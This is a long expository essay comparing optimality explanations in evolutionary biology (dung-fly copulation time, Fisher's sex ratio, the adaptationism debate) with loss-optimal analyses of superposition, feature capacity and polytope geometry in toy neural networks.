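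Rice calls the predicted 41 minutes fairly close to the observed 36, and says that people often take the match to show that Parker had found the main trade-offs. If g(c) is proportional to 1 − e^(−ac), a must be about 0.064 for the optimum to fall at 41 minutes. A male who stops at 36 minutes then fertilises eggs at a rate only 0.5 per cent below the maximum.

Such a small difference could still affect evolution. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, give a standard rule for a simple genetic case that chance outweighs selection when 2Ns is far below 1, where N is the effective population size and s is the fitness disadvantage. If fitness is proportional to the rate of fertilisation, s is 0.005 here, and 2Ns is 100 in a population of 10,000 flies. Selection could then favour 41 minutes over 36, so the flatness of the curve does not fully explain the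 gap.

The model may have left something out. *On the copulation duration of the yellow dung fly* presents a richer model, in which the best duration depends on a male's remaining sperm, how often he meets females and the time of day. It predicts that larger and better-fed males should copulate for longer. If that is right, the average of 36 minutes combines several different best durations.

Parker's model has the parts that most optimality models share. *Some Concerns Regarding Explanatory Pluralism* (Târziu, 2019) sets out the steps for building one, drawing on *Optimality theory in evolutionary biology* (Parker and Maynard Smith, 1990). The modeller asks a question about a trait, lists the alternatives that evolution could plausibly have produced (the *strategy set*), and chooses a *currency*, such as eggs per minute, that stands in for fitness. *Constraints* and trade-offs determine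 how much of the currency each strategy yields, and the modeller then calculates which strategy yields the most. The modeller assumes from the start that the trait has an adaptive explanation, so a good fit supports a particular account of the adaptation but does not test whether the trait is an adaptation.

### Why there are about as many males as females

The best mating time for one fly depends very little on what other flies do, but sex ratios are different because the value of having a son depends on how many sons everyone else has. In *Models of sex ratio evolution*, Seger and Stubblefield credit Darwin, Carl Düsing, Ronald Fisher and others with the central principle that members of the rarer sex tend to have higher fitness. The most famous version is the one Fisher gave in 1930.

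Every child has one mother and one father, so the males of a generation have as many children in total as the females. If 25 males and 75 females produce 300 children, the average male has 12 children and the average female has 4. At that ratio, a couple with four sons can expect 48 grandchildren, while a couple with four daughters can expect 16. If a tendency to have sons is heritable, it will spread and males will become more common. Their advantage shrinks as their share of the population grows, and disappears when the sexes are equally common. The same argument works in reverse if males are in the majority, so a population moves towards 1:1 from either side.

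In symbols, let x be the fraction of males in the population and r the fraction of sons among one couple's children. For a given number of children, the couple's expected grandchildren are proportional to

r/x + (1 − r)/(1 − x)

When x is below 1/2, this rises with r, so a couple does better by having more sons. At the equilibrium, where x is 1/2, it equals 2 for any r, so a couple does equally well with all sons, all daughters or any mixture. The argument therefore determines the sex ratio of the population but not of any one family.

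The 1:1 ratio persists because no couple can gain by departing from it. It is not an optimum in the way that 41 minutes is, because it gives the average couple no more grandchildren than another ratio would. Couples are only competing for shares of the next generation, so the formula gives the average couple, for which r = x, a value of 2 at every sex ratio.

Sons and daughters may also require different amounts of resources to raise. *Darwin, Fisher, and a theory of the evolution of the sex ratio* notes that Fisher's theory is really about how much parents invest in each sex. Rice gives the equilibrium fraction of sons in general as C₂/(C₁ + C₂), where C₁ is the investment a son requires and C₂ the investment a daughter requires. If a son requires twice as much as a daughter, one child in three should be a son, and total investment in the two sexes is then equal.

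### Explaining an outcome without its history

The philosopher Elliott Sober made Fisher's argument his main example in *Equilibrium explanation* (1983). In his view, a causal explanation would describe an earlier state of the population and the forces that moved it to the present one. An equilibrium explanation shows that the outcome would have been the same for any of a wide range of histories. Fisher's argument contains no information about the sex ratio in any particular year, and it holds for nearly every starting ratio, except a population that is all male or all female.

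Rice also argues against a causal reading on the grounds that optimality models depart so far from real populations. They assume infinite population size, perfect inheritance and an unchanging environment, none of which exists, and they compare strategies that may never have competed in the real population. Rice thinks such simplifications often improve the explanation, because they show which details make no difference and allow one model to cover many species with different histories.

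But an explanation can leave out most causes and still be causal. Potochnik (2007), in *Optimality Modeling and Explanatory Generality*, argues that optimality models do this by isolating one part of the causal process, the effect of natural selection on a trait. She was answering the biologist Richard Lewontin, who expected models that track genes to eventually replace optimality models. Potochnik argues that a model that omits genes can remain the best explanation for someone interested in how organisms interact with their environment, provided that adding any of the omitted causes would not greatly change the probability of the outcome.

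Potochnik's test is also useful for networks. In the two-feature network without biases, a run from small random weights ends with an antipodal pair about half the time, but never if the starting signs match. So the loss alone fails the test as an explanation of why a particular run produced the pair. The loss passes for the linear autoencoder, because the starting weights have almost no effect on which features the network eventually stores.

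Skow (2017), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, defends a causal reading in another way, by separating the reasons why something happened from the reasons why those reasons count. Suppose Jill throws a rock at a window and Joan catches it. The window is intact because Joan caught the rock. Jill's throw explains why the catch mattered, but it is not a reason why the window is intact. Skow thinks that today's sex ratio is 1:1 because past ratios were never extreme, and that Fisher's argument explains why this was enough. Similarly, one could say that a network has an antipodal pair because its starting weights had opposite signs, and that the shape of the loss explains why such weights lead to the pair.

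Târziu finds a gap in Rice's case. Potochnik holds that optimality models explain *because* they describe causes. If Rice is right that they do not describe causes, one might conclude that they explain nothing, so he needs another reason to think that they do. Rice later answers that the models show why the outcome was to be expected. Târziu replies that any reliable predictive model does that too. He adds that biologists often reason in the other direction, finding a population at the predicted optimum and concluding that selection must have been strong enough to take it there.

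That last objection is serious for dung flies, because nobody can observe how strong selection was in the past. It is weaker for toy networks, because researchers can check from the loss whether training reached the minimum, and don't have to infer this from the structure that the minimum was meant to explain.

### The argument over adaptationism

The best-known attack on this style of explanation is *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), by Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. Spandrels are roughly triangular spaces that form as a by-product of putting a dome on arches, though they can look as if the architect designed them to hold mosaics. Gould and Lewontin thought that many biological traits were similar by-products, and that biologists paid too little attention to the constraints that development and body plans impose. They also complained that when one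 adaptive story fails, its supporters tend to invent another instead of doubting that the trait is an adaptation.

If that were always possible, no evidence could count against the optimality approach. Orzack and Sober reply that stories about drift or constraint are just as easy to invent, so the charge would make the rival view untestable too. They propose to test specific models and count the successes. First, though, they separate three claims about a trait:

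- natural selection played some role in its evolution;
- natural selection was an important cause of it;
- natural selection is a sufficient explanation of it, and the trait is locally optimal.

Only the last claim is adaptationist, and adaptationism as a general thesis holds that this claim is true of most traits above the molecular level. Selection can be important without being sufficient. For example, if individuals with two different versions of a gene are the fittest, selection has a large effect on the population but cannot make everyone optimal, because such parents also have children with two copies of the same version.

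To test the adaptationist claim, Orzack and Sober compare the data with a *censored* model, in which selection is the only evolutionary force. If the predictions fit, adding drift, mutation or genetic constraints could not improve them much. The fit must be numerical and judged by a stated statistical standard, because otherwise people can see what they like in the data. Orzack and Sober cite one set of wasp sex-ratio data that a textbook praised for its "incredible precision", though another author found "a great deal of scatter" in it.

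How well a model appears to fit also depends on the measure of fit. Many models predict that a female wasp who lays eggs alone should produce only daughters, yet in many species such females almost always produce some sons. A common goodness-of-fit test divides by the expected number of sons, which is zero, so the misfit is infinite. The same model could do well if judged only by the correlation between predicted and observed sex ratios.

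Orzack and Sober require repeated measurements showing that individuals all fit the prediction equally well, because the model is about individuals and a good fit to the average is not enough. For example, if a model predicts that wasps should dig their own nests 60 per cent of the time, the population might match because every wasp mixes the two behaviours in that proportion, or because 60 per cent of wasps always dig and the rest never do, in which case no individual has the predicted strategy.

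Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of published tests and found only two sets of studies that met both requirements. The first set examined digger wasps, which either dig a nest or enter one that another female has dug. In New Hampshire, the observed mix of behaviours did not differ significantly from the prediction, and individual wasps did not differ significantly from one another, so the adaptationist claim looked reasonable. The same model failed for a population in Michigan. The second set measured sex ratios in 12 strains of the parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*. Most strains followed the predicted trends, but the sex ratios did not match the predicted values and the strains differed from one another, so selection appeared to be important but not sufficient.

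By this standard, the agreement between 41 and 36 minutes is weak evidence. It concerns an average, so it can show at most that selection was an important cause.

Orzack and Sober thought that 40 or 50 suitable studies might settle the general question, and that adaptationism would be vindicated if 45 out of 50 traits proved optimal. Such a count could mislead. A study that measures too few individuals will miss differences between them and so favour optimality. A model without selection may also fit the data equally well. Orzack and Sober cite a case in which a selective and a neutral model predict identical distributions, and they accept that a good fit cannot decide between the two. They allow biologists to revise the constraints after a model fails, but only if there are independent grounds for the new ones. That answers the complaint about endless stories in principle, although independent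 evidence about constraints on long-dead ancestors can be hard to find.

### From natural selection to gradient descent

Most parts of an optimality model have a counterpart in the analysis of a toy network:

| Part of the model | Dung flies | Two-feature network without biases |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy set | Possible copulation times | Possible values of the two weights |
| Currency | Eggs per minute, as a proxy for fitness | Population loss |
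| Constraints | 156 minutes of searching and guarding; diminishing returns | One hidden dimension; shared weights; ReLU |
| Trade-off | More eggs now or an earlier start on the next search | Storing a second feature or avoiding interference |
| Assumption about the process | Selection outweighs drift and genetic constraints | Gradient descent reaches the global minimum |

Loss-optimal analyses of toy networks are more like Parker's model than Fisher's, because a network's loss does not depend on other networks.

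For the first few rows, the network is the much easier case. Parker had to assume that more eggs per minute meant greater fitness, whereas the training program computes its loss at every step. Rice points out that biologists often cannot discover which alternatives existed in a population's past. A network's architecture determines which alternatives are possible. Researchers can also repeat training as often as they like, but they cannot rerun the evolution of yellow dung flies with a different search time.

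Both kinds of model remove chance, one by assuming an infinite population, which has no genetic drift, and the other by using the population loss, which has no sampling error because it is equivalent to having infinite data. Both also assume stable conditions. A change in the environment or the training data can move the optimum before the population or network reaches it.

The analogy is weakest in the last row of the table. A population contains many variants at once, and selection makes the fitter ones more common. A training run has only one set of weights at a time, so even much better weights elsewhere have no effect on it.

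Potochnik cites theoretical work on long-term evolution by Ilan Eshel, Marcus Feldman and colleagues. They find that a population converges on an optimum or an evolutionarily stable strategy, whatever its genetic system, if selection on the trait stays constant long enough for a great many mutations to occur. Gradient descent has no such general guarantee. In the two-feature network, it can stay at McGrath's solution however long training continues, even when the antipodal pair has a much lower loss.

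The word "local" means different things in the two fields. Orzack and Sober call a trait *locally* optimal if it is the best of the alternatives open to the population. Flight would help elephants escape predators, but it is not an option for them, so lacking it does not count against their optimality. A *local* minimum of the loss only has to have lower loss than nearby weights. McGrath's solution is a local minimum, but when features are rare it is not locally optimal in Orzack and Sober's sense, because the antipodal pair has lower loss and was available to the same network.

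For the pentagon, Elhage and colleagues trained many networks and kept the one with the lowest loss, which reintroduces a crude form of selection. This is a sensible way to look for the optimum, but it reveals little about what an ordinary run will produce. That requires examining each run, as Orzack and Sober examined individual wasps. When features are rare, only about half of the two-feature networks fit the predicted structure, so the loss is an important cause of their weights but not a sufficient explanation.

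### Few solutions to hard tasks

Optimality reasoning about trained networks also appears in work that compares them with brains. Researchers train a network on a task such as recognising objects, then check whether its internal activity resembles recordings from an animal or person doing a similar task. It often does, and the usual explanation is that the task shaped both. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins (2024) express this as a *contravariance principle*, which says that harder tasks can be solved in fewer ways, so any two solutions are more likely to be alike.

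The two-feature network is a small example because, when features are rare, a strict enough limit on its loss rules out weights with the same sign.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of the principle for networks with several layers. Two networks are *weakly aligned* at a layer if a linear map plus a constant shift converts the activity of one into that of the other. They are *strongly aligned* if their individual neurons match, apart from scale. Weak alignment normally allows rotations that mix neurons. But a ReLU has a kink where its neuron switches on, and a linear map that loses no information cannot remove a kink. So if two networks are weakly aligned both before and after a ReLU, the kinks that affect the next layer must line up, and so must the neurons that produce them.

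The result is stronger when the task requires more neurons. If a layer has 100 neurons and no network of this design can reach the target loss without actually using at least 80 of them, then at least 80 per cent of the neurons must have a match in the other network. Further theorems show that for minimal solutions to hard tasks, weak alignment at the last layer spreads back through all the earlier ones.

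Fisher's equilibrium explanation shows that many starting points lead to one outcome, whereas contravariance rules out most outcomes regardless of how a network might reach them. Contravariance also requires training only to reach the target loss, not to find the global minimum, but the networks must be hardly larger than the task requires. If the layer in the example had 1,000 neurons, the same theorem would guarantee matches for only 8 per cent of them. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable. Their theorems apply to pairs of networks with similar layered designs and the same kind of nonlinearity, so extending them to brains requires assuming that a brain area is close enough to such a network and that it, too, has few more neurons than its task requires.

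## How a fixed number of dimensions is best divided among features

Parker's marginal reasoning about dung flies also applies to a network's hidden dimensions. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) asked how to divide a fixed number of dimensions, m, among n features.

### Measuring a feature's share

The *capacity* of feature i is

Cᵢ = |Wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

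The sum includes j = i, so the denominator is |Wᵢ|⁴ plus the squared overlaps with all other features. A feature has capacity 1 if its column is perpendicular to the rest, and its capacity falls towards 0 as the overlaps grow. By convention, a feature with no weight has capacity 0. In an antipodal pair with equal lengths, each feature has capacity 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. With three columns of equal length at 120 degrees to each other, each feature has capacity 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

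Elhage and colleagues had already defined the *dimensionality* of a feature as |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)², where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. Multiplying the top and bottom by |Wᵢ|² gives the formula for Cᵢ, so the two quantities are the same.

If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Cᵢ is also the squared correlation between xᵢ and the i-th entry of the linear readout WᵀWx. This equality holds only for a linear readout. With a ReLU, an antipodal pair can recover two rare features almost perfectly, although each has a capacity of 1/2. Shi and colleagues therefore treat capacity as a geometric statistic that by itself gives no information about how accurately a network reconstructs a feature.

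The capacities add up to at most m. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give a short proof. Let F = WWᵀ, and suppose that the columns of W span all m dimensions, so that F has an inverse. The denominator of Cᵢ equals WᵢᵀFWᵢ, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|Wᵢ|⁴ ≤ (WᵢᵀFWᵢ)(WᵢᵀF⁻¹Wᵢ)

Dividing by the first bracket shows that Cᵢ is at most WᵢᵀF⁻¹Wᵢ. These upper limits add up to the trace of F⁻¹F, which is m, so the Cᵢ sum to at most m. If the columns span fewer than m dimensions, the same argument limits the sum to that smaller number.

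A network can also waste capacity. Two columns of length 1 at 45 degrees to each other in a plane each have capacity 2/3, so the total is 4/3 when it could be 2.

### The rule of equal marginal returns

Let L(C₁, …, Cₙ) be the lowest loss that weights with those capacities can reach. The marginal benefit of capacity for feature i is −∂L/∂Cᵢ, the rate at which the loss falls as Cᵢ increases. If two features both have capacities strictly between 0 and 1 and their marginal benefits differ, moving a little capacity to the one with the larger benefit lowers the loss. So at the optimum, all features with capacities in that range have the same marginal benefit.

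A Lagrange multiplier λ makes this precise. Minimising L + λ(ΣᵢCᵢ − m), with each Cᵢ between 0 and 1, gives three cases:

- if Cᵢ = 0, then −∂L/∂Cᵢ ≤ λ;
- if 0 < Cᵢ < 1, then −∂L/∂Cᵢ = λ;
- if Cᵢ = 1, then −∂L/∂Cᵢ ≥ λ.

λ acts as a threshold for how much loss reduction each unit of capacity must provide, set so that the features together use exactly m dimensions. A feature gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss by less than λ per unit, and a full dimension if the last small amount still reduces it by more than λ per unit.

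Whether features share a dimension depends on how the marginal benefit changes as a feature gets more capacity. If two identical features divide one dimension and returns diminish, the first half of the dimension given to a feature removes more loss than the second half, so the loss is lowest when each feature gets half. With increasing returns, it is lowest when one feature gets the whole dimension. The marginal benefits are still equal at an even split, but that split is not a minimum because moving capacity to either feature lowers the loss.

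The argument assumes that more capacity for a feature never raises the loss, because otherwise the best network might leave part of the budget unused. Whether this holds depends on the loss, so it needs checking for each model. The argument also assumes that some choice of weights produces any allocation whose shares lie between 0 and 1 and sum to m, which Scherlis and colleagues proved. With one dimension and two features, for example, the weights cos θ and sin θ give capacities of cos²θ and sin²θ, so varying θ gives every possible split. The general proof uses the same kind of rotation to divide one feature's capacity between two.

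The exact definition of capacity matters less. The upper limit in the proof above, WᵢᵀF⁻¹Wᵢ, would also work. It sums to m over all features whenever the columns span all the dimensions, and it gives the same optimum in the model that Scherlis and colleagues solved.

### A model that can be solved

In that model, the network has to compute a weighted sum of squares, y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where each feature xᵢ has a positive coefficient vᵢ. It squares its m hidden values, Wx, and adds the squares to a bias, so its output is |Wx|² + b. The loss is the squared difference between the output and y. Unlike the toy autoencoder, this network has to compute something from its features, and it has only m squaring units for n features.

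The features are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and the same kurtosis k, which here is the average of xᵢ⁴. Scherlis and colleagues call vᵢ the importance of feature i. This differs from the autoencoder's importance I, which multiplies a squared error. Ignoring feature i adds (k − 1)vᵢ² to the loss, so doubling vᵢ quadruples the added loss.

Expanding |Wx|² gives a term |Wᵢ|²xᵢ² for each feature and a term 2(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xᵢxⱼ for each pair. The target contains no products of different features, so these pair terms are pure error. The best bias cancels the average error. Since xᵢ² has variance k − 1, xᵢxⱼ has variance 1 and all these terms are uncorrelated, the expected loss is

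L = (k − 1) Σᵢ (|Wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The loss again depends on feature benefit and interference, but the relative weight of these two terms now depends on the features' kurtosis. Sparse features have high kurtosis, so a wrong coefficient for a feature increases the loss more, relative to interference.

Now write ℓᵢ for the squared length |Wᵢ|². By the definition of capacity, the squared overlaps of feature i with all other features add up to ℓᵢ²/Cᵢ − ℓᵢ². The loss becomes

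L = Σᵢ [ (k − 1)(ℓᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2ℓᵢ²(1/Cᵢ − 1) ]

Each bracket contains the length and capacity of one feature only. The angles between particular features no longer appear, because capacity accounts for all their interference. For a given capacity, the best squared length is

ℓᵢ = (k − 1)vᵢCᵢ / ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2)

and the marginal benefit of capacity is

−∂L/∂Cᵢ = 2ℓᵢ²/Cᵢ² = 2 [ (k − 1)vᵢ / ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2) ]²

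This is never negative, so more capacity never increases the loss. The capacity appears only in the denominator, multiplied by k − 3. Returns therefore diminish when k is above 3, stay constant when k is 3 and increase when k is below 3.

Giving a feature half a dimension instead of ignoring it removes a fraction (k − 1)/(k + 1) of its loss, which is 1/3 at k = 2, 1/2 at k = 3 and 4/5 at k = 9. At k = 9, the total loss when two equal features share a dimension is therefore two-fifths of the loss when one is stored and the other ignored.

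The normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. How sparse a feature must be to exceed that depends on the values it takes when active. If these are uniform on an interval centred on zero, k = 9/(5p), and sharing lowers the loss when p is below 0.6. If they are always 1 or −1 (before rescaling to variance 1), k = 1/p, and p must be below 1/3. If they are normally distributed, any sparsity is enough. Shi and colleagues warn against applying the threshold to other models without checking such assumptions.

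To find the full allocation, write the common marginal benefit as 2t². Every feature that shares dimensions then has ℓᵢ/Cᵢ = t, and for k above 3

Cᵢ = ((k − 1)vᵢ/t − 2) / (k − 3)

with negative results replaced by 0 and results above 1 replaced by 1. A feature gets a full dimension if vᵢ is at least t, and nothing if vᵢ is at most 2t/(k − 1). The value of t follows from the requirement that the capacities add up to m. For k below 3, the m features with the largest coefficients get a dimension each and the network ignores the rest.

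### Six features in three dimensions

Suppose there are six features and three dimensions, with k = 9, which corresponds to p = 0.2 for centred uniform features. Five features have vᵢ = 1 and the first has v₁ = V. As long as all six share, their capacities add up to 3 when t = 4(5 + V)/15. The first feature's capacity is then

C₁ = 5V/(5 + V) − 1/3

The first feature's capacity is 1/2 at V = 1, as it should be for six equal features. It reaches 1 at V = 20/11, or about 1.82, where the other five features share the remaining two dimensions, with 2/5 each. It reaches 0 at V = 5/14, or about 0.36, where the other five have 3/5 each. Between these values the capacity changes smoothly. The first feature gets its own dimension when ignoring it would add about 3.3 times as much loss as ignoring any one of the others, and it gets no capacity when ignoring it would add about an eighth as much.

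The same calculation for other kurtoses gives the phase diagram:

| Activation probability | Kurtosis | Ignored up to V = | Full dimension from V = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 0.36 | 1.82 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.18 | 2.13 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 0.02 | 2.46 |

As features become sparser, the lower border falls towards zero, so the best network stores even very unimportant features. The upper border levels off at 2.5 because capacity in this limit is proportional to vᵢ. Five ordinary features that share two dimensions have a capacity of 2/5 each, so a feature with 2.5 times their coefficient has a capacity of exactly 1, which is a full dimension. A feature above that ratio gets a full dimension at any sparsity.

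When k is 3 or less, the first feature jumps from no capacity to a full dimension as V passes 1. Scherlis and colleagues compare the diagram to that of a physical system in which a line of abrupt transitions ends at a critical point, beyond which the change is continuous. At the critical point, where k = 3 and V = 1, every allocation that uses all three dimensions has the same loss.

### Blocks

Scherlis and colleagues call an embedding *efficient* if its capacities add up to the full m. Reaching this limit requires equality in the proof's Cauchy–Schwarz step, which holds only if F multiplies each stored column by some number λ. Because F is symmetric, columns with different values of λ must be perpendicular. The features therefore fall into *blocks* that occupy mutually perpendicular subspaces. Within a block, each feature's capacity is its squared length divided by λ, and the capacities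 add up to the block's number of dimensions.

Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined network that has three dimensions for the features "rock", "paper", "scissors", "heads" and "tails". The first three form a triangle in a plane, with capacity 2/3 each, and the two coin features form an antipodal pair on a perpendicular axis, with capacity 1/2 each. Doubling the length of both coin columns would not change any of the capacities.

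The matrix of a single block has perpendicular rows of equal length, and Scherlis and colleagues call it *semiorthogonal*. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) identifies it with a *tight frame* in mathematics. Tight frames were already known to minimise interference. Benedetto and Fickus proved that, for n vectors of length 1 in m dimensions with n greater than m, the squared overlaps, including each vector's overlap with itself, add up to at least n²/m, and that tight frames reach this minimum (recounted in *Preconditioning techniques in frame theory and probabilistic frames*, 2015). *Physical laws governing finite tight frames* (Casazza, Fickus and colleagues, 2003) classifies the best arrangements when the vectors have prescribed, possibly unequal lengths. The quantity minimised there is the interference term of the quadratic model,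 apart from a constant.

If a network puts its features in one large block, they can divide the capacity in any proportion, but their squared lengths must follow the same proportion. If it uses several small blocks, it can scale each block separately, but the capacities within each block must add up to a whole number.

The quadratic model favours one large block because its optimum already requires ℓᵢ/Cᵢ to be the same for all sharing features. If V = 1.2 in the example above, the first feature has capacity 0.634 and the others 0.473 each. No smaller group of these capacities adds up to a whole number, so the six features cannot split into separate blocks. If all six features are equal, they can split into three antipodal pairs, which give each feature a capacity of 1/2. Six directions along the diagonals of an icosahedron, where every pair overlaps by 1/√5 or −1/√5, also give each feature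 a capacity of 1/2. If the feature vectors have the same lengths in both arrangements, the quadratic model gives both the same loss.

ReLU autoencoders tend to form small blocks, such as antipodal pairs and other polytopes. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that this is because the feature vectors' lengths are constrained. When a single feature is active, the autoencoder multiplies its value by the squared length of its vector before adding the bias, so that length should be close to 1 however much capacity the feature has. A large block with unequal capacities would make the lengths unequal too.

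This is only part of the explanation, because equal features could all have length 1 in a large block. The signs of the overlaps also matter. Antipodal pairs have no positive overlaps. The icosahedron has six diagonals, and at most four directions in three dimensions can all be at obtuse angles to each other, so some of the overlaps among the diagonals must be positive. Each positive overlap sends about 45 per cent of the active feature's value to a wrong output, unless a negative bias removes it.

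Block size also affects how hard a network is to interpret. With small blocks, rotating the coordinates can make each neuron respond to only a few features, but in a large block, neurons respond to many features whatever the coordinates.

### Losses that do not separate

The comparison with the icosahedron shows a serious limit of the calculation. Lengths and capacities determine the loss in the quadratic model, but in a ReLU network two arrangements with the same lengths and capacities can have different losses. Squaring the overlaps discards their signs, which affect a ReLU's output. Capacity therefore cannot distinguish the antipodal pair in the two-feature network from McGrath's solution with two equal weights, because each feature has capacity 1/2 in both.

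The rule of equal marginal returns still applies if L is the lowest loss achievable with each allocation and more capacity never raises L. But one feature's marginal benefit may then depend on the capacities of all the others, and finding L requires solving the packing problem that the quadratic model avoids. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) considers the simplest sparse case, a ReLU autoencoder with exactly one active feature per input. Its derivation stops at the formula for the loss because the best W and b could not be found.

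Even the premise that a network should use all its capacity is weaker with a ReLU. For example, three columns of length 1 can lie in a plane at 0, 90 and 225 degrees. None of their overlaps is positive, so the network recovers any single active feature exactly without a bias. Yet the features' capacities are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/2, which leaves a sixth of a dimension unused. When features are so rare that they almost never occur together, leaving this capacity unused adds almost nothing to the loss.

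Trained autoencoders use nearly all their capacity. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 of them on 1,024 equally important features, with 16 to 512 hidden dimensions and sparsities from 0 to 99 per cent. The features' capacities added up to nearly the number of hidden dimensions throughout, falling slightly short when features were very sparse. For the narrowest networks, this is weak evidence that training divides capacity well, because 1,024 random unit vectors in 16 dimensions would already use about 99 per cent of the capacity. The evidence is much stronger at 512 dimensions, where random unit vectors would use only about two-thirds.

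Scherlis and colleagues tested the phase diagram by training networks with six features and three dimensions. For the quadratic model, the results agreed well with the calculated diagram. They also replaced the squaring function, in both the network and the target, with a ReLU or with GeLU, a smoothed version of ReLU. The exact borders depend on the quadratic loss, but the general shape stayed the same. Dense features switched abruptly between 0 and 1, while sparse features changed gradually, sharing dimensions in between.

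Autoencoders like the one Elhage and colleagues used matched the prediction less closely. Scherlis and colleagues trained them with the same three activation functions, and with either three or five hidden dimensions for the six features. Features again shared dimensions when they were sparse. But over a large part of the diagram where the quadratic model predicts a steady rise in the varied feature's capacity, that capacity stayed close to 1/2, presumably because the feature belonged to an antipodal pair.

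With three dimensions, the autoencoders also made a feature share a dimension when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other, but with five dimensions they did not. In the quadratic model, a feature with more than 2.5 times the others' coefficient always has its own dimension.

The loss formulas for antipodal pairs suggest why, at least for a ReLU and features uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose that one feature has importance I and the other five have importance 1. In three dimensions, six features fit as three pairs. Giving the important feature its own dimension leaves two dimensions for five features, which can hold two pairs if the network drops the fifth feature. The three pairs have the lower loss as long as

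I < 2/p − 2.5

which is almost 200 when p = 0.01. A pentagon might hold the other five features at a lower loss and so reduce this figure. In five dimensions, the important feature can have its own dimension without forcing the network to drop anything, since the other five features need only one pair among them. The choice is then simply which two features should share, and the important one should stay out of the pair as soon as I exceeds 1.

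## Best solutions for networks with many features

Finding the exact minimum for a ReLU autoencoder is laborious even with two features. For hundreds or thousands of features, researchers have looked for patterns in trained networks, solved approximations that become accurate in large networks, and proved upper and lower bounds. Most of this work assumes that all features have the same importance and activation probability.

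### Pairs, triangles and other polytopes

Elhage and colleagues trained autoencoders with 400 identical features and 30 hidden dimensions at many sparsities. The column for a stored feature has length close to 1 and the column for a dropped feature has length close to 0, so the sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of stored features. Dividing 30 by this sum gives the dimensions per stored feature. This ratio fell as features became sparser, but it tended to stay at 1 and at 1/2, remaining near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsities. At 1/2, the network stores about 60 features as 30 antipodal pairs and drops the other 340, although all 400 are identical.

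The capacities of individual features clustered at a few fractions. If k features share d dimensions equally and use them fully, each has capacity d/k, and each observed fraction matched a particular arrangement:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature | Features stored if all 30 dimensions were used this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 40 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 45 |
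| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 60 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 75 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 80 |

Elhage and colleagues compare this to the *Thomson problem*, which asks how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves when they repel each other. Suppose that a fixed number of features have columns of length 1, all biases are zero and only one feature is active at a time. The feature benefit is then constant, and the rest of the loss is proportional to

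Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Minimising this sum is like spreading electrons over a sphere, but with a different kind of repulsion. Some of the best arrangements are the same. Four electrons form a tetrahedron, and eight form a square antiprism, which is a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees.

Five electrons form a triangular bipyramid. If five features in this arrangement shared three dimensions equally, each would have a capacity of 3/5. The trained networks had no cluster at 3/5, because a bipyramid is a triangle with a perpendicular antipodal pair. The triangle's features fall into the cluster at 2/3, and the pair's fall into the cluster at 1/2. Elhage and colleagues suggest that larger arrangements may often be similar combinations, which would explain why one-, two- and three-dimensional shapes appear in a layer with 30 dimensions.

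The analogy assumes a fixed number of features, so it does not determine how many the network should store. A standard result in geometry is that if no two directions have a positive overlap, they split into mutually perpendicular groups, each with at most d + 1 directions in d dimensions. When the features in a full group are equal, they form an antipodal pair, a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Antipodal pairs fit the most features, 2m in m dimensions. Any further feature with a column of length 1 must overlap positively with another and so requires a negative bias. This is probably part of why the curve sticks at 1/2.

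One can also compare how much each arrangement lowers the loss per dimension, since there are always more features waiting to be stored. With columns of length 1 and zero biases for stored features, the reductions are:

- one feature per dimension: p/3 − p²/4;
- antipodal pairs: 2p/3 − 5p²/6;
- triangles: p/2 − 9p²/16 − p³/16.

The best arrangement switches between pairs and single features at p = 4/7, as in the two-feature network, which is consistent with the two sticky values. Triangles are never the best of the three. Either the triangles in trained networks achieve a lower loss through lengths and biases that this comparison leaves out, or those networks had not reached the optimum.

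So far the polytopes are mainly an empirical observation, and theory explains them only partly. Ivanov and colleagues classify the possible arrangements by their symmetries. Their classification covers all the shapes in the table, but it assumes that the network uses its full capacity instead of deriving this from the loss. In two dimensions, regular polygons are at least critical points of a simplified loss. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be partly specific to their model.

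### Three numbers that describe a large network

With thousands of features, each output receives interference from many others, and the exact position of any one direction matters less. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, used this to simplify the problem. Their autoencoder has separate encoder and decoder matrices, whose product M is an n × n matrix of rank at most m. Before the ReLU, output i is

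Mᵢᵢxᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Mᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ

The first term is the signal and the sum is interference. Cowsik and colleagues trained networks with up to 8,192 identical features. As n grew, the diagonal entry of M, the bias and the typical size of the interference each became nearly the same for every feature. In one network with 512 features and p = 0.045, the diagonal entries were 1.29 ± 0.01 and the biases −0.18 ± 0.01. No small set of off-diagonal entries dominated a row, so the interference should be close to normally distributed.

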